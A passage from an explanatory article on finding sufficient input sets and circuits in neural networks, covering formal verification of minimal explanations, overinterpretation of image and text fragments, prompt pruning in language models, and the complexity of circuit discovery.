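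If the check fails, the method takes a possible counterexample from the smaller network and runs the original network on it. If the original changes its answer too, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise the counterexample is an artefact of the simplification, so the method restores some units and tries again. It starts with 10% of the units and adds 10% at each step, up to the full network.

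The selector is small enough to work through by hand. To check {s, a} with ε = 1, we can replace the b-unit with its range, which is 0, and prove the set sufficient using only the remaining unit. For {a, b}, the b-unit's range is 0 to 1. At s = 0 the a-unit outputs 0, so the smaller network's score could be anything from 0 to 1, while the original network's score is 1. The apparent counterexample is therefore spurious, and we have to restore the b-unit to complete the proof.

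Bassan and colleagues tested the method on digits, the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and German traffic signs. The arrows in the table go from ordinary remove-and-verify to the version with abstraction. The times are for complete runs, and the set sizes are for runs stopped after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively.

| Images | Network | ε | Average time | Pixels kept at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
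| Digits | 7 hidden layers of 200 sigmoid units | 0.01 | 208 s → 122 s | 409 → 204 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 convolutional and 2 fully connected hidden layers, ReLU | 0.001 | 1,838 s → 1,181 s | 449 → 308 of 1,024 |
| Traffic signs | 2 convolutional and 1 fully connected hidden layer, sigmoid | 0.01 | 23,504 s → 10,235 s | 502 → 231 of 1,024 |

(An appendix table gives 101.7 pixels for the traffic signs, but this looks like the standard deviation for the slower method, copied into the wrong column.)

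The early checks save time because they are fast. For traffic signs, a check took an average of 1.9 seconds with 10% of the units and 15.7 seconds with 90%. A full explanation of one sign still took almost three hours.

Bassan and colleagues prove that their method returns a minimal set, but the proof assumes that the final check on the full network is exact. Two of the three networks use sigmoid units, which are curved rather than piecewise linear, so the verifier may have had to rely on outer ranges. If those ranges were too wide, the sets may include pixels the network didn't need.

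The same caution applies to a comparison with two methods that lack proofs. On 100 images from each dataset, the sets from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of digits, 3% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 17% of traffic signs, while the figures for SIS were 22%, 0% and 6%. Yet the SIS sets withstood the adversarial tests described earlier for 98% of digits, even though those attacks could change each pixel by 0.12 instead of 0.01.

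The two experiments used different networks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Attacks can also overstate how sufficient a set is, while verifiers that rely on ranges can understate it.

### Reusing what earlier checks learned

Remove-and-verify runs many similar checks on one network, and most verifiers start from scratch each time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that records *conflicts*, the combinations of active and inactive units that earlier checks ruled out.

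For example, suppose we fix only b at 1 in the selector and let s and a take any value from 0 to 1. The b-unit can't have a negative total, because s can't exceed 1. The set {b} is insufficient, so we fix a as well and check {a, b}. The new region lies inside the old one, so the b-unit's total still can't be negative, and the verifier can reuse that conflict. If we had freed b instead, the region would have grown and the conflict might no longer hold.

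The method can therefore reuse conflicts only after a check fails or times out and some features go back into the set. It can't reuse them after a successful removal, the step that makes an explanation smaller, and this limits the benefit. In a test on 1,000 traffic signs, only 70 produced conflicts that the method could reuse. For those 70, reuse reduced the average set size at the time limit from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, and during the first 20 seconds the ordinary method was sometimes slightly ahead. The paper's headline speed-up of 1.9 times comes from a different task, in which the verifier repeatedly splits the input region and every new region lies inside an old one.

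The size of these sets is more informative than the difference between them. Elsaleh and colleagues let the omitted pixels take any value. If the images were the usual 32 by 32 pixels, the sets covered about 82% of each picture. They are far larger than those Bassan and colleagues found for traffic signs with an ε of 0.01, although the 70 images were probably harder than average and the time limit may have stopped many searches early.

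### Networks in which every input acts alone

Another approach is to build networks for which smallest sets are easy to find. A *neural additive model* has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

$$F(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

Suppose the model decides 1 when F is at least 0. For each feature, let Δᵢ be the largest amount by which fᵢ can fall when the feature moves by up to ε. Because each feature affects only its own term, the worst cases can all happen together, and the total fall is the sum of the separate ones. A set S is therefore sufficient exactly when

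$$\sum_{i\notin S}\Delta_i\le F(x).$$

The limit on the total fall works as it does in a single linear region of a ReLU network, although here the individual curves can have any shape. The same greedy method therefore gives a smallest sufficient set. It frees the features with the smallest falls first and stops before the total exceeds F(x). No other choice could free more features, because any other group of the same size would have at least as large a total fall.

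For example, suppose the score is 5 and the four features have falls of 1, 1, 2 and 5. Freeing the first three uses up 4 of the 5, so the smallest set contains only the last feature. Remove-and-verify could free the last feature first, which would use up all 5 and leave a minimal set of three.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to find how far each small network's output can fall. The verifier repeatedly halves the interval that contains each network's lowest output until the intervals are narrow enough to rank the features, and it can do this for all features in parallel. A binary search through the ranking then finds the cut-off.

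The paper describes the number of queries as logarithmic in the number of features, while Refaeli and colleagues describe it as linear. They seem to be counting different things. The binary search needs only a logarithmic number of queries, but the preparation has to examine every feature's network, so the total work grows at least linearly. Both growth rates are much lower than that of an exponential search.

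People often interpret additive models by plotting each feature's curve from sampled points. Bassan and colleagues point out that the samples may miss a narrow dip deep enough to change the decision, a mistake that a verifier avoids.

But an additive model can't compute the selector, because no input can change the effect of another. The selector outputs 1 for 110 and 001, and 0 for 010 and 101 (in the order s, a, b). In each pair, every feature is 0 once and 1 once, so an additive model would give both pairs the same total score. That is impossible, because the first pair needs two scores of at least 0 and the second needs two scores below 0. Smallest sets are therefore easy to find in a class of models that can't contain a switch, and a switch is what makes an omitted input's role hard to see.

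### Bringing interactions back

Refaeli and colleagues study models that add up the outputs of small networks, each of which takes several features. The *order* of a model is the largest number of features that any one of these networks takes. The ReLU selector has order 2, because one of its units depends on s and a, and the other on s and b.

They prove that finding a smallest sufficient set is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even if the order of the interactions can't exceed some fixed constant. The proof starts from logical formulas that join short "and" clauses with "or". Each clause becomes a small network that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The sum of the outputs minus 1/2 is positive exactly when the formula is true. Finding a smallest sufficient set for this model would then solve a problem about the formula that is known to be hard. That problem is hard even when every clause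 is short, so the interactions can be small too.

We can no longer find each worst case separately and add them up, because the networks now share features, and a value that lowers one output may raise another. In the selector, if we keep {a, b} and change s from 1 to 0, the a-unit falls by 1 but the b-unit rises by 1.

One way round this is to add up the networks' largest falls anyway. Refaeli and colleagues call a set *strongly sufficient* if the decision would stay the same even if the omitted features' values were set separately for each small network. This condition is stricter than necessary, so every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient in the ordinary sense. A verifier calculates bounds on each network's largest fall, and an optimisation program searches for the smallest set that keeps the total within the budget. If the bounds are too loose to determine the size of that set,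 the verifier tightens them. The number of rounds is at most linear in the size of the model.

Only one of the selector's two pairs meets the condition for strong sufficiency. With {s, a} fixed, neither unit can fall, so the set passes. With {a, b} fixed, the a-unit can fall from 1 to 0, and the condition doesn't count the b-unit's rise. The set fails because the score exceeds the threshold by only 0.5.

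The result is reversed for the network that compares a with b first, relu(a + b − 1) + relu(a − b + s − 1) + relu(b − a − s). Its first unit produces the whole output at s = a = b = 1. That unit stays at 1 if we fix {a, b} but can fall to 0 if we fix {s, a}. In both networks, the strongly sufficient pair is therefore the one that feeds the unit producing the answer. Ordinary sufficiency can't distinguish the two networks. Refaeli and colleagues introduced strong sufficiency to save computation. These two tiny networks don't show that it would reveal which path produces the answer in a trained network.

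The other approach is to merge the features of any two networks that share a feature into one group, and to continue until no groups overlap. The worst cases in different groups are then independent, so we can add up their falls exactly and find a smallest set in the ordinary sense. This works well if every group is small, because the method may have to consider every subset of a group. It doesn't help with the selector, because its two units share s, which puts all three features in one group.

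Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine tabular datasets with 8 to 30 features. Here are five of the results for models with small groups. The baseline is whichever of two remove-and-verify orders produced smaller sets on average.

| Dataset | Number of features | Features kept: smallest set | Features kept: baseline | Time: smallest set | Time: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14 | 19.5% | 23.7% | 867 s | 1,090 s |
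| California Housing | 8 | 15.7% | 15.8% | 50 s | 10 s |
| COMPAS | 13 | 19.7% | 23.7% | 40 s | 168 s |
| German Credit | 20 | 31.3% | 54.8% | 216 s | 1,620 s |
| HELOC | 22 | 21.1% | 55.2% | 710 s | 2,991 s |

The new method gave the smallest sets on average on all nine datasets and was fastest on seven. The paper mentions only California Housing as an exception on speed, but its table shows that one baseline was also faster on Diabetes. Some of the largest differences in size may come from baseline runs that hit the time limit before trying to remove every feature.

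With strong sufficiency, the method was usually much faster, but its sets were the smallest on only four of the nine datasets. The heart patient's five-feature explanation comes from this version. Refaeli and colleagues say that no explanation with four or fewer features exists, but their method proves this only for strongly sufficient sets, so a smaller set might still be sufficient in the ordinary sense.

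Interactions also make explanations slower to compute. On four of the datasets, each explanation took an average of one to six seconds for purely additive models and 40 to 243 seconds for models with small interacting groups. Interactions improved accuracy slightly on California Housing, from 86.2% to 87.8%, and on COMPAS, from 66.5% to 68.0%, but not on heart disease.

For a model of bicycle rentals with 12 features, allowing interactions among three features instead of two raised the average time from 243 to 914 seconds. With four, only 32% of the explanations finished within an hour.

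Refaeli and colleagues also suggest a way to apply this to an ordinary network, which is to detect its most important interactions and then train a new model that contains only those. On two medical datasets, the largest interacting groups had three or four features, and the method found a smallest sufficient set for every patient in about a minute on average. But accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% on one dataset and from 86.9% to 83.6% on the other. The guarantee covers only the new model, so a set that is sufficient there may not be sufficient for the original network.

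### The largest networks so far

The largest network with published dimensions in these experiments is the CIFAR-10 classifier that Bassan and colleagues explained in 2025. Its listed layers contain about 4.2 million weights, almost all in one fully connected layer. The count is approximate because the listed dimensions don't quite match. That layer takes 32,768 values, which 64 square channels can't supply. Refaeli and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that verifiers still can't handle state-of-the-art networks, and large language models have billions of weights.

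The guarantee for the CIFAR-10 network is also very narrow. Bassan and colleagues reduced ε to 0.001 because small changes easily altered the network's answers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file, so no other image stored in that format lies within the region the proof covers.

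## What follows when a meaningless fragment is sufficient?

When a network is too large to verify, the evidence that a fragment is sufficient comes from masking or deleting other parts of the input. These searches often find fragments that make no sense to people. The best-known examples come from experiments in 2018 and 2020 on models that are now old (recurrent networks for text and convolutional networks for images).

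### Questions cut down to a word or two

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a method they call *input reduction*. It repeatedly deletes the least important word for as long as the prediction stays the same. The importance of word i is the amount of confidence the model loses without it:

$$g(x_i\mid x)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i}),$$

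where y is the original prediction and x₋ᵢ is the text without that word. Calculating this directly takes one model run per word, so Feng and colleagues estimate it for all the words at once from a gradient. They also use a beam search, which follows several promising deletions at each step instead of one, to find shorter texts.

Feng and colleagues tested models on three tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by marking a phrase in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. They shortened only the question or hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or picture intact.

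One SQuAD paragraph says that Nikola Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. The search reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, the search left 2.3 words in SQuAD and VQA questions and 1.5 in SNLI hypotheses. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

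For each task, Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. Other workers compared each reduced text with one of the same length made by deleting words at random.

| Task | Human score, full text | Human score, reduced text | Preferred reduced text to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3% |
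| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6% |

(The SQuAD scores measure word overlap with the correct answer. The others are percentages correct.)

The model also got the reduced versions of these examples right, but only because the search rejects any deletion that changes the prediction. People found most of the reduced texts much harder, though their score barely fell when the right answer was "neither". They may choose that label when a hypothesis contains very little information.

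The word "did" is sufficient here only in a weak sense. The model also received the whole paragraph, and the test deleted the other words of the question instead of replacing them. Under the strict definition, every question about the paragraph with "did" in the same place would have to get the same answer. A model that behaved like that could hardly have scored 77% on SQuAD, which includes different questions about the same paragraph.

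In another of their examples, a paragraph says where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word the search deletes is "Broncos". The model's confidence hardly changes, although a person can no longer tell which team the question is about, so the model doesn't need the team's name to give this answer. We would have to replace "Broncos" with the other team's name to find out whether the model ignores the name.

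### Photographs with 95% of their pixels missing

Carter and colleagues found similar results for images in a 2020 study. They call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in a part of the image that means nothing to people.

Carter and colleagues used SIS, the masking search described earlier, on three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have 1,024 pixels and belong to ten classes. On average, between 2.2% and 2.5% of the pixels, or about 25, were enough to keep a network at least 99% confident. They then kept the last 5% of pixels to survive backward selection in every image and set the rest to zero. The networks were slightly more confident on these fragments than on the full images, and almost equally accurate.

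Four people tried to classify fragments of 100 images. They got 19.2% right with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Random guessing gives 10%, and an earlier estimate put human accuracy on full images at about 94%. The search had chosen the pixels to suit a network, so these results don't show how well people would do with the 5% most useful to them.

For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and larger photographs, they used the gradient version of the search on a network called Inception v3. Among images that the network classified with at least 90% confidence, it needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels to stay that confident. The averages for individual classes ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds. Many of these pixels lay near the border or outside the object. The pixels traced the plate and the table in a picture of a pizza, and showed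 only sky in a picture of a traffic light.

### Can a new network learn from the fragments?

The accuracy on fragments is less surprising than it looks, because backward selection selects pixels that preserve the network's confidence in its original prediction. A network that was right on the full image will therefore usually be right on the fragment. To test whether the fragments contain information about the true class, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on them and tested those networks on fragments of unseen images. For comparison, they also trained networks on equally large sets of random pixels.

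The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly. The fragments contain 5% of the pixels for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNet.

| Network | Trained on full images: full | Fragments | Random pixels | Trained and tested on fragments | Trained and tested on random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
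| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2 | 73.9 | 0.8 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 45.1 | 0.3 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments carry real statistical signals, which a network can use to classify new images from the same dataset. The fragments clearly carry a signal, but some of it may come from the search used to find them.

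Carter and colleagues also trained networks on image fragments that a different network had selected, and the new network's accuracy followed that of the network that selected the pixels. ResNet20 gets 92.5% of full CIFAR-10 images right, but when trained on ResNet18's fragments, it got 94.9% of the test fragments right, close to ResNet18's own accuracy of 95.2%. ResNet18's accuracy dropped to 92.5% when it was trained on ResNet20's fragments.

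A likely explanation is that the choice of pixels acts as a code for the original network's prediction, as it might in networks trained to output their own sufficient sets. Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the *predicted* class so that the true label couldn't leak into the test images. But the prediction is right more than 90% of the time, so recovering it is almost as useful as recovering the true label. Training a network on the pixels' positions without their colours would show how much this matters.

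On ImageNet, the comparison with random pixels also weakens the claim. A network trained on random pixels reached 64.5%, only seven points below one trained on Inception v3's fragments. When an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the top five guesses, the network trained on random pixels did slightly better, with 85.4% against 83.7%. Ten per cent of a 299-by-299-pixel photograph is almost 9,000 pixels, which still give a coarse version of the whole picture when spread evenly.

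The new networks also did badly on full images. After training on CIFAR-10 fragments, ResNet20 and ResNet18 each classified about 21% of full images correctly, and VGG16 classified 42%. Carter and colleagues point out that full images differ from these networks' training data, and that a network trained on fragments may use different features from one trained on full images. We therefore can't use the retraining test to determine which features the original network used.

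In *When Less Is More*, Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022) set a harder task, training a second network to simplify images so that a classifier could learn from the simple versions and still recognise the originals. Accuracy fell as the images became simpler, and it fell more for CIFAR-10 than for simpler datasets such as handwritten digits. They measured simplicity by how many bits a generative model needs to encode an image, so we can't compare their results directly with a percentage of pixels. But the drop in accuracy suggests that CIFAR-10 images contain less unnecessary information than the 5% result implies.

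### Does the network rely on the fragment?

The network may rely on the fragment when it classifies the full image, or the search may merely have found a masked image on which the network happens to be confident.

A fragment that looks meaningless out of context can still be good evidence. Schirrmeister and colleagues overlaid horizontal or vertical stripes on photographs and trained a classifier to tell which way the stripes ran. Their simplifier removed almost everything except the tips of the vertical stripes, which were enough for the classifier to tell the two directions apart. Similarly, if the sky in a photograph helps to predict a traffic light, training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use the sky.

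But a fragment can also be sufficient and informative without the network relying on it. In the ReLU selector at s = a = b = 1, keeping b and masking s and a with 0 still gives an output of 1. That output comes from the b-unit, which contributes nothing on the full input. Yet b would pass a retraining test. It equals the correct output for six of the eight possible inputs, so a new model that sees only b could be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

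Networks often misclassify CIFAR-10 fragments that were selected using a different network. Carter and colleagues selected fragments of the test images using one ResNet18, which classified 94.8% of them correctly. They then tested the same fragments on other networks trained on full images. A second ResNet18, with the same design and training data but different random starting weights, classified 25.8% correctly. A ResNet20 classified 29.2% correctly, and a VGG16 27.5%.

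Carter and colleagues infer that different networks rely on different signals in the same images. That may be true, but we would see the same result if the search exploited quirks in how one network responds to a nearly blank image. Like the two selector networks, two image classifiers can give the same outputs on ordinary inputs but different outputs on masked ones.

Transfer is sometimes better. Feng and colleagues took 50 reduced SNLI examples from each of the three classes, and a network with a different architecture made the same prediction for 81.3% of them. This may be partly because both networks had the full premise. It may also be because people who write SNLI hypotheses leave clues to the label in their choice of words, so a model can learn to predict the label without the premise. A single word can then be a real clue that both networks have learned. This makes it more plausible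 that the networks also use such words in full hypotheses, though it doesn't prove that they do in any particular example.

To test reliance more directly, we could keep the fragment and vary the rest of the image, or change only the fragment. In the verifier experiments described earlier, on another CIFAR-10 network, the verifier could not certify any of 100 sets found by SIS, even when the omitted pixels could change by only a thousandth of their range. So the pixels outside such a set may still be able to change the answer, even though replacing them with grey doesn't.

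Carter and colleagues also found that fragments were smaller for misclassified CIFAR-10 images than for correctly classified ones. This is surprising because the networks were less confident on the misclassified images, and a search usually needs more pixels to reach a fixed confidence when the network's initial confidence is lower. Carter and colleagues take the smaller fragments as a sign that overinterpretation leads to real mistakes. A later study of ImageNet models found the opposite.

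### Newer image classifiers

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 models, three of each type, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Its search tool, ReX, ranks pixels by how often they appear in combinations that preserve the prediction, then adds them to a blank image in that order until the model gives its original answer.

| Type of model | Average share of pixels needed | Accuracy |
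|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 (convolutional) | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA (transformer) | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT (transformer) | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet-152 (convolutional) | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception (convolutional) | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

The effect therefore persists. Some of the most accurate models need the fewest pixels, including a billion-parameter model that needs 5.4% of an image's pixels. The sufficient sets also still differ between models. On a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets), overlap between the best models of each type averaged between 0.14 and 0.30. Some of this disagreement may come from the search, because one image can contain several separate sufficient sets and Kelly and colleagues compared only the top-ranked one.

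The sizes also depend on the search. ReX needed 23.9% of the image for Inception v3, while Carter and colleagues needed 9.1% to reach a stricter standard of 90% confidence. They used only images on which the network was already that confident, which may explain part of the gap. Both searches are approximate, so smaller sets may exist.

Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, and that the size of a set also reflects how well a model copes with unfamiliar masked images. If so, a small set could be a strength. A person who can recognise a dog from its ear may still use the rest of the dog when it is visible. The sets covered 2.6 percentage points more of the image for incorrect predictions than for correct ones. The CIFAR-10 experiment used different models, images and stopping rules, so neither result gives us a general way to spot mistakes.

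The evidence that the newer models' fragments are meaningless is weaker. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier tests in which ReX's sets almost always lay inside the object or overlapped it. Carter and colleagues found a nonsensical-looking set for a vision transformer, but present it only as an illustration.

In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) found compact sufficient regions centred on the object for ConvNeXt and vision transformers. Their search fills the omitted area with a mixture of blurred and heavily distorted copies of the same photograph, and requires the model's output to hold under random cropping, rotation and colour changes. A scattered set of pixels that works only on one exact grey image would fail this test, so at least some of the strangeness of earlier fragments may come from how people searched for them. But the blurred copy still shows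 the rough layout of the scene, and the selected region may be sufficient only in combination with it.

### Language models

The recent experiments on language models are less direct tests. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened the worked examples in a prompt instead of the question itself. They had six models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, turn programming requests into logical formulas. Their search deleted pieces of a 1,749-character example as long as the model still produced the right formulas for two test requests, and reran each successful test to check that the result wasn't a fluke.

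On average, 65% of the characters could be removed, ranging from 38% to 87%. The remaining text was mostly labels, conditions and logical expressions, while the explanatory prose disappeared. It is much shorter than what a person would write, but still meaningful because it preserves the pattern the model has to copy. Some models' shortened examples also worked for most of the other models. However, there were only two test requests, so a deleted passage might still matter for a third.

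Pruned prompts can work better than the originals. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that pruned prompts also often outperform the unnatural strings of words found by earlier automatic searches. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), accuracy consistently improved when the paper's method suppressed words it had identified as inert. Those words must have affected some of the answers, even though the models didn't need them to answer correctly.

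*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions shortened by a fixed grammatical rule. The mildest version drops words such as articles and prepositions. Stricter versions keep only nouns, verbs and numbers, then only nouns and numbers, and finally at most 15 of these. Accuracy fell at the mildest level and collapsed at the strictest ones. The models also tended to write longer answers, with GPT-5.4 averaging 18 extra tokens at the mildest level.

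Modern language models may still have the problem that Feng and colleagues found. The older image classifiers also failed completely on random pixels, and only a search guided by the network found the 5% that worked. To repeat the 2018 experiment on a current model, we would need a similar search over the words of the question.

### Making networks less confident on fragments

Carter and colleagues tried two remedies. One is an *ensemble*, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18s raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 96.1%, and its sufficient fragments were larger than those of its members. That makes sense if fragments are specific to one network, because a fragment that is sufficient for one member will usually be insufficient for the others.

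The other remedy is *input dropout*, which sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero during both training and testing. It lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points on ordinary images but raised it by 5.3 to 6.3 points on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The fragments grew larger with input dropout too.

Carter and colleagues treat larger fragments as an improvement because people could classify them more easily. But size is only indirect evidence that a network has begun to use more meaningful features. Correcting the networks' overconfidence had less effect. After Carter and colleagues rescaled each network's confidence to match its actual accuracy, the average fragment grew from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18. It grew to 8.3% for VGG16, but only 23 images still reached 99% confidence, compared with 9,048 before. Fragments from a network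 trained to resist adversarial attacks also looked meaningless.

Feng and colleagues instead continued training each model on both ordinary examples and fragments. They trained it to be uncertain on the fragments by maximising the *entropy* of its predictions, which is highest when the model gives every answer the same probability. They then ran input reduction again.

| Task | Model accuracy, before → after | Words left | Human score on reduced text |
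|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.4 → 78.0 | 2.3 → 5.0 | 31.7 → 51.6 |
| SNLI | 85.7 → 85.7 | 1.5 → 2.2 | 27.7 → 32.4 (follows), 52.7 → 50.5 (neither), 60.6 → 63.9 (contradicts) |
| VQA | 61.6 → 61.5 | 2.3 → 2.9 | 40.6 → 51.9 |

The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", and the model's confidence on the new fragment was 0.52. Training on randomly shortened texts of the same length didn't have this effect, so the training had to use the specific fragments that had been sufficient for the models' predictions.

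If the SQuAD model had needed its strong response to "did" to answer full questions, we would expect its accuracy on them to fall after extra training removed that response. Instead, accuracy rose slightly, which suggests that the model's confidence on such fragments was mostly a side effect of training that never taught it when to give low confidence. But the extra training changed the model's weights, so it may have learned a new way to answer full questions, or simply learned to recognise questions that are too short.

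## Does a sufficient input show which path the network took?

A sufficient input doesn't show which path the network took. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A set S of input features is sufficient for the output.
2. More than one mechanism could produce that output while the features in S keep their observed values.
3. Therefore, S alone doesn't identify the mechanism that produced it.

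A verifier can prove the first premise, and masking can make it plausible. The second premise can hold because two networks compute the same function through different mechanisms, as the selector networks f and g do on yes/no inputs. It can also hold because a single network switches mechanisms while S stays fixed. For example, when a and b are fixed at 1 in f = relu(a + s − 1) + relu(b − s), the a-unit produces the output if s = 1 and the b-unit produces it if s = 0.

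Sufficient sets are still evidence about the mechanism, because they rule out any mechanism that would give different sets. For example, at s = a = b = 1, {a} isn't sufficient for the selector, so the network can't simply be copying a. In practice, training may leave only one plausible mechanism for some networks, but we would have to learn that from something other than the sufficient sets.

Carter and colleagues accept part of this, since they leave the model's internal operations out of their rationales to keep the method faithful to any model. But they also suggest that clustering the rationales from many inputs can reveal general principles behind a model's decisions. Clusters can show which input patterns recur, but they can't distinguish f from g, because the two networks have the same strictly sufficient sets on all eight yes/no inputs.

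### Looking for a sufficient path inside the network

The smallest group of neurons that preserves a network's output isn't necessarily the path the network took. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, by Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, shows that such a group can consist largely of neurons that were inactive when the network processed the original input. Earlier researchers had switched off about 87% of the neurons in VGG-16, an image classifier, without changing its prediction, and described the remaining neurons as critical paths.

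This can happen because switching off one neuron changes what later neurons receive. For example, suppose we add a layer to the selector, with three units that copy s, a and b and pass them on to the a-unit and the b-unit. This doesn't change the network's output on any input. At s = a = b = 1, all three copies are active, the a-unit outputs 1 and the b-unit outputs 0. Here is what happens if we keep some units and set the others to 0.

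| Units kept | a-unit | b-unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| all five | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s-copy, a-copy, a-unit | 1 | off | 1 |
| b-copy, b-unit | off | 1 | 1 |
| s-copy, b-copy, b-unit | off | 0 | 0 |

The smallest group that preserves the output is {b-copy, b-unit}. But the b-unit contributed nothing on the original input, because s held it at 0. It became active only when we removed the s-copy. The group that produced the answer has three units, so a search for the smallest group would reject it.

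To show that this can happen in a real network, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm designed to find bad paths. At each step, it estimates how much each neuron affects the output and removes the active neuron with the least effect. As active neurons are removed, inactive ones can become active and replace them in producing the output. They ran the algorithm on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons they kept had been inactive on the original photograph.

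That figure shows only what the pruning objective permits, since they built the algorithm to produce this result. Their test of a published method, Distillation Guided Routing, is better evidence about ordinary practice. The method multiplies each neuron's activation by an adjustable number and searches for small numbers that preserve the output. When the numbers all started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been inactive. When they started at random values, the selected paths differed more from the original activity. As with masked inputs, the result depends partly on how the search begins.

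Khakzar and colleagues also generated images that drew the strongest response when the network could use only a selected path. For a photograph of figs, most of the paths found by pruning produced images that looked like noise. Distillation Guided Routing again did better when its numbers started at 1.

### Choosing neurons by their contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting the neurons that contribute most to the output instead. The simplest version asks how much the output would change if we set one neuron to 0. Testing every neuron would take one run each, so they estimate the change from the neuron's activation and the slope of the output with respect to it:

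$$c_i = \left| a_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i} \right|.$$

A second version approximates the Shapley values of the neurons in each layer by averaging slopes as the activations rise from 0. Both versions give an inactive neuron a contribution of 0, so neither can select an inactive neuron while any active neuron with a nonzero score remains.

So we can't treat the absence of inactive neurons as evidence that the method works, because the formula guarantees it. The generated images are better evidence, since the paths chosen by contribution still gave images of figs with 98% of the neurons removed. Khakzar and colleagues also used the paths to rank pixels, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the network. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with Grad-CAM, an established method for highlighting image regions, and more than when they applied the same contribution formulas directly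 to pixels. As with the image fragments, though, retraining doesn't show which pixels the original network used.

For the five-unit selector at s = a = b = 1, the estimate gives the s-copy, the a-copy and the a-unit a score of 1 each, and the other two units 0. It therefore finds the right path, but the s-copy's score is a bad estimate of how much the output would change if the s-copy were set to 0. The b-unit would take over and the output would stay at 1, so the true change is 0. A method that calculated the change exactly would leave out the s-copy.

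### Circuits as sufficient internal parts

In circuit discovery, researchers make a similar search inside the network. They choose a behaviour, such as correctly answering a certain type of question, and look for a small set of components that can produce it. To test a proposed circuit, they usually keep the activations inside it, replace those outside it and check whether the behaviour persists. A sufficient circuit is the internal counterpart of a sufficient input, and the replacement values act as the mask.

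The choice of replacement causes the same problem here as it does for inputs. Setting activations to 0 is simple but somewhat arbitrary, so many researchers use average activations or copy activations from a run on another input, which they call *patching*. Suppose we keep {b-copy, b-unit} in the five-unit selector and patch the other units. If the replacements come from the input s = a = b = 0, the b-unit becomes active and the output stays at 1. If they come from s = 1, a = b = 0, the s-copy holds the b-unit at 0 and the output falls to 0. The circuit that actually produced the answer, {s-copy, a-copy, a-unit}, keeps the output at 1 with both replacements. Trying several replacements can therefore reveal a circuit that works only because the replacement activated it.

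In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard it is to find different types of circuit. They call a circuit *local* if it has to match the network only on a known list of inputs, and *global* if it has to match the network on every possible input. In the two-unit selector, the a-unit alone is a local circuit for s = a = b = 1, but a global circuit needs both units.

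| Task | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most a given size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
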